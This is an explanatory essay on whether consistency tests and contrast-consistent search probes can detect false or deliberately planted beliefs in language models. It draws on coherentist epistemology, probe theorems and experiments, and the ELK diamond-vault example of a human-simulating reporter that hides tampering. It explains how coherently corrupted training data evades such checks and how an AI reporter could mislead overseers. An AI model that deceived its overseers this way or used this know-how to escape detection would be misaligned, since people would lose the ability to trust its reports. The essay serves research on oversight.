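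A sincere but mistaken model would also pass. Yamin and colleagues note that a decision maker can hold inaccurate beliefs "in good faith". Suppose a model believes that high glucose readings are harmless. It will give many diabetic patients a low probability of diabetes and so leave them undiagnosed. It passes even though the tester knows every patient's true condition, because the tester uses that knowledge to look for information the model has withheld, and the model's decisions contain no more information about who is ill than its probabilities do.

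### Ten passes in a row

Bayes' rule can show how much a series of passes should reassure a tester. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of being uncorrupted, a 9% chance of having an isolated corruption and a 1% chance of having a coherent one. Suppose also that uncorrupted and coherently corrupted models always pass a consistency test, while a model with an isolated corruption passes each test half the time, independently of the other tests.

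It is easiest to imagine 100,000 models and remove each one at its first failure.

| Tests passed | Uncorrupted models left | Isolated corruption | Coherent corruption | Chance that a remaining model is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 90,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 5.76% |
| 2 | 90,000 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 3.49% |
| 5 | 90,000 | 281 | 1,000 | 1.40% |
| 10 | 90,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 1.11% |

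After n passes, the probability of corruption is

(0.09 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.90 + 0.09 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.01).

As n grows, 0.5ⁿ approaches zero and the result approaches 0.01/0.91, or about 1.10%. More tests cannot bring it below that. The first ten tests lower the risk by almost nine percentage points, and a million more would lower it by only about another hundredth of a point.

The ten passes are still useful because they rule out nearly nine-tenths of the original risk. They rule out that much only because most of the corruption was isolated. If the chances were 1% for isolated corruption and 9% for coherent corruption, ten passes would lower the total only from 10% to 9.1%. The chance of coherent corruption doesn't fall in either case. In the original example it rises slightly, from 1% to 1.10%, because the tests remove other models and leave all the coherently corrupted ones.

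Even uncorrupted models often fail consistency tests, so a 100% pass rate is unrealistic. This doesn't change the limit on what passing can prove, as long as uncorrupted and coherently corrupted models pass equally often. If both passed 80% of the time and models with isolated corruptions passed 40% of the time, a model that had passed ten tests would have the same chance of being corrupted as if those rates were 100% and 50%.

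The tests also have to be independent for each kind of model. Ten rewordings of one question may amount to a single test, in which case the probability of corruption is still 5.76% after ten passes. Some isolated corruptions may also fall outside what the questions cover. If a tenth of them did, the models with those corruptions would always pass too, and the limit would be about 2.1%.

The most important assumption is that coherently corrupted models pass *exactly* as often as uncorrupted ones. If corrupted models failed one test in a hundred, the probability of corruption would fall to about 0.4% after a hundred passes and below 0.01% after five hundred. So the limit applies only to corruption that contains no contradictions the tests can find.

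### Agreeing witnesses

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis asked how fallible memories could add up to knowledge. He compared them to witnesses who aren't very reliable but independently tell the same story. Because there are so many possible false stories, the witnesses would be unlikely to tell the same one by chance.

Agreement among independent witnesses can be strong evidence even if each witness is usually wrong. Suppose one of a hundred people committed a robbery, and each is equally likely to be guilty. Each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 people at random. A witness is therefore eleven times as likely to name John if he is guilty (10%) as if he is innocent (about 0.9%), so each independent report naming him multiplies the odds of his guilt by eleven. Those odds start at 1 to 99, so the probability that he is guilty is 10%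 after one report, 55% after two and 93% after three.

If the second and third witnesses just repeat what the first one said, John's probability of guilt stays at 10%, and a hundred more copies wouldn't change it. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) quotes Lewis making the same exception. Lewis said that a set of statements made up to fit together is like a novel. He also thought it absurd that unreliable witnesses could serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement".

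Philosophers in this debate usually mean more by coherence than freedom from contradiction. For Lewis, each statement in a coherent set must become more probable if the others are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of three claims about John: he was at the scene of the robbery, he owns the right type of gun, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None of these follows logically from the others, but they support each other. A good novel has this kind of coherence, and a set of false beliefs about cakes can have it too, since very hot ovens would make short baking times more likely.

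### Can agreement create credibility?

Laurence BonJour gave coherence a larger role in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He was responding to an old problem, which is that every belief seems to need a reason, that reason needs a further reason, and so on without end. He argued that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a system is justified if it is coherent enough. This view is called coherentism.

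The standard objection is that every coherent system of beliefs is incompatible with others that are equally coherent. If coherence were enough for justification, people would be justified in believing any of these systems. This objection is close to the possible-worlds argument, but it concerns what we are justified in believing rather than what a test can detect.

BonJour tried to meet the objection by giving a special role to beliefs that arise without inference, such as those we form when we look at something. For him, a justified system of beliefs has to treat a reasonable variety of these as highly reliable, so it can't be cut off from observation as a novel can. It isn't clear that this helps with a language model that answers only from what it learned in training, because it receives no new observations during the test.

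BonJour also thought Lewis was too cautious in requiring each witness to have some credibility before their agreement could count. He argued that agreement among independent witnesses can establish the truth even if none of them has any credibility alone.

Olsson proved that Lewis was right about this, given the usual way of stating the dispute in terms of probability. A report has no credibility if hearing it leaves the probability of its claim unchanged. A witness who gives such a report is just as likely to name John when he is innocent as when he is guilty, so the report multiplies the odds of his guilt by one. If the reports are independent, any number of them together still multiply the odds by one, so John's probability of guilt in the robbery example stays at 1%.

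Defenders of BonJour have questioned the definitions. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Olsson describes a reply from William Roche, who reads BonJour as saying only that a single report makes its claim 50% likely. If John is one of a hundred suspects, one such report is already strong evidence against him, and two independent ones would raise the probability of his guilt to 99%. But on this reading the witnesses do have credibility in Lewis's sense. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues instead that such theorems have limited consequences for what we are justified in believing. BonJour himself later moved away from coherentism.

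### Is a more coherent story more probable?

Even if coherence can't create credibility, a tester might hope to use it to compare two models. Perhaps the more coherent answers are also more likely to be true.

This requires a way to measure coherence, which has proved difficult. In an example from Olsson, the people in a town who like parties are exactly the students, the people who watch birds are exactly those in their eighties, and very few people in their eighties are students. Four claims are made about a murder suspect: that the suspect is a student, likes parties, is in their eighties and watches birds. Lewis's definition counts these claims as coherent, because each becomes more probable if the rest are true, but the first two hardly fit with the last two.

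Later proposals conflict. One divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is, which gives two witnesses a perfect score whenever they say exactly the same thing. Another divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities, so witnesses who agree score higher when their shared claim is more specific.

Bovens and Hartmann showed in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that no measure of coherence can give the tester a guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more credible, other things being equal. This holds even under favourable conditions, in which the sources are independent and partly reliable.

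Two invented stories illustrate the idea behind their result. Each contains three claims and has a 10% chance of being entirely true.

- In the first story, there is a 20% chance that exactly one claim is false and a 70% chance that all three are.
- In the second story, there is a 90% chance that exactly two claims are false.

Three independent witnesses tell each story, each reporting one claim. If they are twice as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, each false claim in a possible outcome halves that outcome's weight. The first story then has a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2 × ½ + 0.7 × ⅛), or about 35%, and the second has 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × ¼), or about 31%. If they are ten times as likely instead, the second story becomes the more probable one, at 92% compared with 83% for the first.

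A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, so it has to rank the stories the same way in both cases. Ranking the first story higher is wrong when the witnesses are more reliable, and ranking the second higher is wrong when they are less reliable. Calling the stories equally coherent doesn't help, because Bovens and Hartmann require equally coherent sets to be equally probable.

Olsson later proved a related result for two witnesses who say the same thing. He let the initial probability of their claim vary, whereas Bovens and Hartmann held the initial probability of the whole story fixed. Schupbach (2007), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, objected to Bovens and Hartmann's choice of what to hold fixed and showed that other plausible choices avoid their result. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was more probable in most cases for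 almost all the established measures.

Coherence may be a useful rule of thumb when the sources are independent, but a tester can't tell from coherence alone how likely a model's beliefs are to be true. Olsson makes this point against Lewis, who sometimes wrote as if enough coherence would make a set of memories highly probable, however low the credibility of each one. The less credible the memories are, the more of them must agree to reach the same probability. Someone testing a language model would therefore need to know how reliable its separate answers are, which is usually what the test was meant to find out.

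### Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a different reason to trust a coherent set of beliefs. He argued that anyone's beliefs must be mostly true, because of what it takes to have beliefs at all. He presented this as part of a coherence theory of truth and knowledge, but later had doubts about calling his view of truth a coherence theory (Glanzberg 2018, *The Concept of Truth*).

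Simonelli explains the argument with the example of someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. When a rabbit is in plain view, the interpreter assumes that the speaker believes there is a rabbit, because that is what the speaker ought to believe. Without many assumptions like this, the interpreter couldn't work out what any of the speaker's words mean. Davidson concluded that we can understand somebody as having beliefs only if we take most of them to be true. He also held that, in the most basic cases, a belief is about whatever causes it.

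On this view, some worlds that seem false might not be. Suppose a model learned the encyclopedia that Gu and colleagues made by changing the names and shifting the dates in real facts, so that Mumbai became Crescendo. An interpreter who traced the pages to their origin might decide that "Crescendo" is the model's word for Mumbai and that the dates belong to a different calendar. Most of the model's beliefs about Crescendo would then be true. This interpretation would be harder to defend if the model also had ordinary beliefs about Mumbai and denied that the two cities were the same.

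The argument does much less to rule out a false belief about one subject. A model can be right about ovens, thermometers and flour and still be wrong about the temperature at which cakes bake. On Davidson's view, it needs many true beliefs about cakes for its false belief to be about cakes at all. A tester who accepted his conclusion would know that most of the model's beliefs were true, but not whether a particular belief was true.

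Many philosophers also reject Davidson's conclusion. In *Davidson and Skepticism*, Bueno (2005) distinguishes three forms of scepticism and argues that Davidson's reasoning answers none of them.

### One model as many witnesses

Lewis and BonJour both require sources to be independent, and the two impossibility proofs assume that they are. To apply their reasoning to a language model, we have to treat its answers as the reports of separate witnesses. Davidson's argument depends on what beliefs are and what causes them, so it doesn't need independent sources.

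Olsson calls two reports independent if each is directly influenced only by the fact it describes. Independent reports can still tend to agree, because the truth may influence both. Two reports are dependent if one still helps to predict the other once we know the facts.

The cake answers fail this condition. Once the model answers 450°F, we can predict that it will give 232°C when asked for Celsius, although from the facts alone we would have expected 177°C. The second answer comes from the same false belief as the first, so it is like the report of a witness who copies another. The agreement between the two answers is therefore no reason to multiply the odds again.

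A model's beliefs can still be partly independent if they come from different texts. The model might have learned baking temperatures from one set of recipes, baking times from another, and what burns a cake from complaints about ovens. If the writers worked separately and the resulting beliefs fit together, Lewis's argument gives us some reason to believe them. That reason is weaker if the writers copied from each other, but Olsson notes that a little dependence doesn't entirely cancel the value of agreement.

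Training combines all these texts in one network, and a tester who sees only the answers usually can't tell which beliefs came from separate sources. Someone who writes the training texts to support a false claim can make the temperatures, times and advice about burning agree. Even if the texts look like the work of thousands of people, their agreement isn't evidence for the claim, because they were written to agree.

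Paleka and colleagues mention training a model to be consistent as a possible use of their methods, but this could also make its consistency weaker evidence. If training rewards a model for giving answers that agree, its answers may agree whether or not they are true, like those of coached witnesses. Asking a second model adds evidence only to the extent that the two models don't share their errors.

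## Does contrast-consistent search escape the limit by reading activations?

Coached witnesses can tell a consistent false story and still know what happened. Similarly, a language model's activations might contain information about the truth that its answers leave out. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for that information without using labels that mark statements as true or false.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because ordinary training can teach models to state falsehoods. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one rewarded for convincing people may learn to make errors they can't detect. Such a model might still represent the truth internally, because doing so helps with many tasks. Burns and colleagues proposed to find this representation by searching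 the activations for a feature that satisfies the rules of logic, assuming that few features other than truth would satisfy them.

### How the method works

CCS needs a set of yes-or-no questions and access to the model's activations.

1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair. One of the texts is true and the other is false, but the method doesn't use any information about which.
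2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Normalise the activations. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, which has nothing to do with truth. To remove its effect, take the average activations of all the texts that end in "Yes" and subtract them from each of those texts' activations. Then do the same for the texts that end in "No".
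4. Train a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

If a is the list of normalised activations, w the list of weights and b the constant, the score is

σ(w·a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The score is supposed to be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts w and b to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For one pair, let Y be the score of the text ending in "Yes" and N the score of the text ending in "No". The loss has two terms:

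- consistency: (Y + N − 1)²
- confidence: (the smaller of Y and N)²

The consistency term is the negation rule. A probe could satisfy that rule by scoring every statement 0.5, so the confidence term penalises the probe unless at least one of the two scores in a pair is close to zero. The total loss is the average over all pairs.

Suppose the question is whether cakes bake at 450°F, and a half-trained probe gives Y = 0.3 and N = 0.8. The consistency term is (0.3 + 0.8 − 1)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.10. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25, all of it from the confidence term. Scores of 0.02 and 0.98 would have a loss of 0.0004, so training pushes the probe towards scores like these. But scores of 0.98 and 0.02 would have the same loss and give the opposite answer.

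To get an answer from the probe, Burns and colleagues average Y and 1 − N, both of which estimate the probability of "yes". In the example, the average of 0.3 and 0.2 is 0.25, so the answer is "no".

Reversing every score leaves the loss essentially the same, so a trained probe might give high scores to true texts or to false ones. In their experiments, Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy both ways and kept the higher figure. This uses the true answers, though only to make one choice for each test set, and it means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

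They also described a way to determine the sign without the true answers. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, so the side the probe puts it on is the false side.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all small by current standards, on ten datasets that covered film reviews, news topics, common sense and reading comprehension. For comparison, they also asked the models the questions without worked examples (zero-shot prompting) and adjusted the answers so that both options came up equally often. They trained an ordinary probe with the correct labels as an upper benchmark.

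| Model | Asking the model | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average excludes the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was four percentage points more accurate than asking the model, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. It was still much less accurate than the probe trained with labels, so the activations contained a lot of information that CCS didn't find.

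Probes trained on one dataset often worked on others. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, which is hard to explain if they had only learned something specific to product reviews.

In the experiment closest to the method's purpose, Burns and colleagues put absurd questions and answers, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, before the real ones. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations seem to have still encoded correct answers that its outputs got wrong. However, Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the added answers were correct, so the drop may have come from the unusual format rather than from the model imitating falsehoods.

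### Any set of answers can reach the lowest loss

These results don't show that the loss picks out truth, and two theorems in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) imply that it can't do so by itself.

The first theorem applies to any set of yes-or-no answers to the questions, whether they are true, false or chosen by coin flips. For each question, h is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The theorem concerns a probe that gives each pair the scores Y = h and N = 1 − h.

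1. The consistency term is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0.
2. One of h and 1 − h is always zero, so the smaller of them is zero, and so is the confidence term.
3. Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero. This probe therefore has the lowest possible loss.
4. The average of Y and 1 − N is h, so the probe gives exactly the answers we started with.

Every set of answers therefore has a probe with the lowest possible loss. We can apply this to the earlier cake example if we rewrite its questions as yes-or-no questions.

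| Question | True answer | Isolated corruption | Coherent corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do cakes bake at 450°F? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do they bake at 232°C? | No | No | Yes |
| Do they bake above 400°F? | No | No | Yes |
| Do they bake hotter than cookies, which need 375°F? | No | No | Yes |
| Lowest loss of a probe that gives these answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CCS loss can't distinguish the coherent corruption from the truth, as we might expect from the possible-worlds argument. It also can't detect the isolated corruption, even though those answers contradict one another, because each term in the loss involves only one question and its two answers. In this respect CCS is a weaker test than asking the model the four questions and comparing its replies. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) argues that a probe with incoherent outputs doesn't reveal a belief, and the CCS loss doesn't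 guarantee that a probe's outputs are coherent.

### Reversing a group of answers

Real probes never score exactly 0 or 1, because σ only approaches those values. The second theorem covers probes with any scores and shows that we can change a probe's answers to whatever we like without changing its loss.

For this theorem, Farquhar and colleagues first corrected an asymmetry in the confidence term, which rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. If a probe had to give every text the same score, the original loss would be lowest at an arbitrary value, 0.4. Their corrected term is the square of the smallest of Y, N, 1 − Y and 1 − N.

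We can start with any probe and any set of answers we want it to give. We leave its scores alone wherever it already gives the answer we want, and replace Y with 1 − Y and N with 1 − N everywhere else.

1. The amount by which the scores miss the negation rule was Y + N − 1. It is now (1 − Y) + (1 − N) − 1, which is the same amount with the opposite sign, so its square hasn't changed.
2. The corrected confidence term uses the smallest of four numbers. The replacement only changes their order, so that term hasn't changed either.
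3. The probe's probability of "yes" was the average of Y and 1 − N. It is now 1 minus that average, so the answer is reversed (unless the probability was exactly 50%).

In the worked example, scores of 0.3 and 0.8 become 0.7 and 0.2. The answer changes from "no" to "yes", but the consistency term stays at 0.01 and the corrected confidence term stays at 0.2² = 0.04. Swapping the two original scores, to give 0.8 and 0.3, also reverses the answer and leaves even the original loss unchanged.

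Suppose a probe answers a hundred questions correctly, twelve of them about cakes. Reversing all twelve answers about cakes produces a new probe with the same loss. Reversing only five of them, or any other selection from the hundred, also leaves the loss unchanged. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer the questions, and each has a probe with this same loss.

The method for settling the sign doesn't help here. Suppose the probe puts "cakes bake at 450°F" on one side and "cats are fish" on the other, and a tester joins the two statements with "and". If the probe's answers describe a world where cakes do bake at 450°F, the joined statement falls on the same side as "cats are fish", and the tester correctly concludes that this is the false side. That leaves "cakes bake at 450°F" on the true side. The method picks one sign for all the questions, so it can detect a probe that reverses every answer, but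 not one that reverses only the answers about cakes.

Adding further consistency measures doesn't necessarily help. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) extends CCS to pairs of opposed statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". One of its measures, the contradiction index, estimates how likely the model is to accept both statements or reject both. In the paper's simulated examples, the index scores a model that contradicts itself at 0.74, but it barely distinguishes a model that accepts the harmless statement and rejects the harmful one (0.17) from a model with the reverse opinions (0.20).

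### Would training find such a probe?

The theorems prove that these probes exist, but not that training would ever produce one, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A probe with the right scores might not be linear, in which case CCS with a linear probe couldn't learn it. Even if several linear probes have the same low loss, training may tend to find one in particular, which could be the probe that tracks truth.

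Restricting the search to linear probes excludes more sets of answers when there are more questions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) notes that there can easily be fewer texts than activations. In that case, a linear probe can usually produce almost any set of answers to the training questions. With many more questions, it can produce only sets of answers that match some fixed weighting of the activations.

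Evidence suggests that one direction can match the truth on most questions and its opposite on a single topic. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used correct labels to train a linear probe for factual answers on Google's Gemma 3. They then fed the model a ready-made conversation in which it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe's scores for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. For questions related to the conversation, the probe now scored the false answers above the true ones. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role, so its beliefs may not have changed, but the result does show that a linear probe's scores can be reversed for one group of questions.

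Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS learns by adding distractions to the texts. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B with extra training in following instructions. For each experiment they trained fifty probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also tried two standard methods for unlabelled data: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

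In the simplest experiment, the questions asked whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all three methods at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means had instead learned to separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, as had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The effect was weaker on T5-FLAN-XXL.

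Real prompts are unlikely to end with "Banana", so another experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with, then stated that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. On Chinchilla, the three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to classify the reviews. T5-FLAN-XXL gave a similar result only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out, however, that a probe could get the same result without representing what Alice believes, by detecting whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

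The last of these experiments comes closest to a coherent corruption. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and half the texts were about companies. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Her answers are the true ones with one group reversed, as in the second theorem. The prompt never gave her answer to the final question.

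On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answers about companies but did well on everything else, so testing only the other topics would not have revealed the problem. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers about companies. The effect didn't appear on the other two models. T5-FLAN-XXL remained accurate on all topics, and T5-11B did poorly on the other topics whether or not Alice disliked capitalism. So CCS can learn a set of answers with one topic reversed, but this experiment doesn't show that it usually will.

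### What the consistency rule contributes

CCS does only slightly better than a method that leaves out the negation rule, which suggests that the rule isn't what leads it to the truth. Burns and colleagues tested such a method by subtracting the activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text in each pair, then using PCA to find the direction along which these differences varied most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Emmons drew attention to this result in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* (2023), and argued that writing the questions as contrast pairs accounts for almost all of CCS's success. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two unrelated methods with the same accuracies would.

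PCA doesn't ignore consistency altogether, though. If y and n are the values of the two texts along some direction, then after normalisation the variance of their difference is

average of y² + average of n² − 2 × average of y × n.

The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when y and n have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to explain why CCS favours prominent features. Because PCA on contrast pairs also favours opposition between the two texts, the closeness of the two methods shows that the CCS loss adds little to PCA, not that the opposition is irrelevant.

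Schouten and Bloem separated the two terms of the loss more directly by training probes with only one term at a time, on five datasets where CCS worked well with Meta's Llama-2-7B.

| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
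| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term did badly by itself, while the confidence term alone did nearly as well as the full loss. Burns and colleagues had added the confidence term to stop the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, but Schouten and Bloem found that it also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Without it, the probe can settle on a direction along which the activations hardly vary. All its scores are then close to 0.5, so each pair trivially adds up to about 1.

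They concluded that a probe should make the sum of each pair's values small relative to the values themselves. This version has an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on random starting weights, and it is about as accurate as CCS. Both approaches work best when the two texts in a pair differ in a single prominent way. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary CCS averaged 54% accuracy.

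The most prominent difference between a statement and its negation may be grammatical. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained CCS probes on activations from Meta's LLaMA 30B, using simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013 in the three layers reported, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

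In one layer, the scores of statements without a negation averaged 0.990 and those of negated statements 0.012, though only about half of the statements without a negation were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not". A negation detector gives opposite and confident scores to every pair, so it satisfies both terms of the loss. Normalisation should have removed this difference but didn't. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better normalisation might, but they expect other properties to cause the same problem. For example, the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also add up to 1.

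Normalisation can also remove the average difference between true and false texts. If the right answer to every question is "no", for example, every text ending in "No" is true and every text ending in "Yes" is false, so subtracting the average for each ending removes that difference too. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that Burns and colleagues always used balanced training sets, and shows that unbalanced ones can make the method fail. A tester who doesn't know the answers can't easily make sure that half of them are "yes".

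### Removing the distractions

Laurito and colleagues found a partial fix for the distractions. They began by asking why the random words affect the method at all, since it looks for differences between the two texts in a pair and "banana" appears in both.

Their explanation is that a network may represent *combinations* of features. Suppose one activation has these values, depending on the label and the random word in a text about a film review:

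| | Banana | Shed |
|---|---|---|
| Text with the label "positive" | +1 | −1 |
| Text with the label "negative" | −1 | +1 |

This activation always has opposite values for the two texts in a pair, so a probe that uses it can be perfectly consistent while answering "positive" for every "Banana" review and "negative" for every "Shed" review. Ordinary normalisation doesn't remove it, because its average is already zero over both the "positive" texts and the "negative" ones.

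The repair, called cluster normalisation, groups similar pairs and normalises each group separately. Within the "Banana" group, the "positive" texts average +1 and the "negative" texts average −1. Subtracting these averages leaves zero everywhere, which removes the distraction. The subtraction barely changes an activation that tracks whether the label is right for the review, because about half the reviews in the group are positive and the activation's average is therefore already close to zero. To avoid sorting the pairs by truth, Laurito and colleagues group them by the average of each pair's activations, in which differences between the two texts should cancel out.

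They repeated the experiments with Mistral-7B and five other models. Mistral's results on the film reviews were:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% |

Probes trained with labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, so the repair recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. Across all their experiments, Laurito and colleagues found weaker distraction effects than Farquhar and colleagues. They couldn't reproduce the anti-capitalist Alice result on any of the three models they tried. CCS stayed accurate on those models with either form of normalisation.

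Cluster normalisation also doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what it is simulating. In one experiment, Mistral judged statements chosen to exploit common misconceptions. Prompts that presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith raised the accuracy of CCS from 66% to 76%, and the normalisation made almost no difference. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with or without the professor, so the activations contained information about the right answers in both cases.

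There is also no reason to expect cluster normalisation to remove a reversal that affects a whole topic. Suppose it puts all the texts about companies in one group, where Alice's answers are the opposite of the right ones. If the right answers are evenly split, so are hers, and subtracting the group's averages removes neither. Normalisation works on "Banana" because the word has the same effect on every pair in its group, whatever the review says, whereas a coherent set of false answers varies from question to question just as the true answers do.

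### What a perfect reader of beliefs would report

If somebody solved all these problems and built a probe that showed exactly what a model believes, the probe would expose a model that believes cakes bake at 350°F but says 450°F. Burns and colleagues hoped to detect this kind of mismatch between what a model says and what it believes. They gave the example of AI agents trained to play the board game Diplomacy, which might learn to lie to other players while still representing internally that they are lying.

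If the model sincerely believes that cakes bake at 450°F, there is no difference between what it says and what it believes for a probe to detect. A perfect probe would correctly show that the model believes the claim, since the probe measures only the model's beliefs. A tester who took that result as a sign of truth would accept the false claim.

A better probe can't remove this limitation. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt Harding's three 2023 requirements for a pattern of activations to count as representing something: it must carry information about the thing, the system must use it, and it must be able to misrepresent the thing. A model's representation of truth must therefore be able to mark a false claim as true, and when it does, a probe that reads it accurately will also mark the claim as true.

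They also describe a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those predictions or use them when he buys shares. A probe trained to give true answers might work the same way. If a model is sincerely wrong about 12 questions out of 100, a perfect reader of its beliefs gives 88 true answers. A probe that gave 100 true answers would misreport the model's beliefs on the other 12. It could get those 12 right only if the activations still contained some information about the right answers, and the tester would need anchors to find out which answers to reverse.

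## Can coherence single out the truth among rival coherent answers?

A network's activations might contain the right answers alongside other sets of answers that are just as consistent, such as the answers most people would give. A tester then needs a way to tell which set is true.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a rival to the truth that is especially hard to rule out. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond looks safe. But some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief put up a screen showing a picture of the diamond. The diamond would still look safe in the predicted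 video, but the predictor must in some sense have predicted the screen too, or it couldn't have predicted the picture.

To get at that information, developers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's activations. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
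- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

When the screen goes up, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. Training can't distinguish them, because their answers differ only in cases that nobody can label. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator will score better in training because it copies the mistake.

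The human simulator's answers fit together because they all come from one picture of the world. Christiano and colleagues represent that picture as a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on a few other variables. The simulator fills in the whole network so that it explains the video. If someone asks whether the diamond is on its pedestal, whether anybody came in and whether the camera is working, the simulator describes an uneventful night. The answers don't contradict each other because such a night is possible.

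The predictor still has the right information, so this isn't a corrupted belief. But a tester who sees only the reporter's answers is in the same position as one questioning a coherently corrupted model.

### Trying to catch the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues proposed a series of training methods and looked for a counterexample to each, meaning a way a network could work that would make the method fail. A counterexample has to be possible but needn't be likely, so it shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it would fail on a real network.

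One proposal is to compare answers across plans. If two nearly identical plans both involve tampering but it is visible in only one, a human simulator will report tampering only in that one, which looks suspicious.

In a statistical version, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, and some plans have a property X that looks innocent but helps to corrupt the camera. When X is present, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, so it predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know what X does assigns 1% to each.

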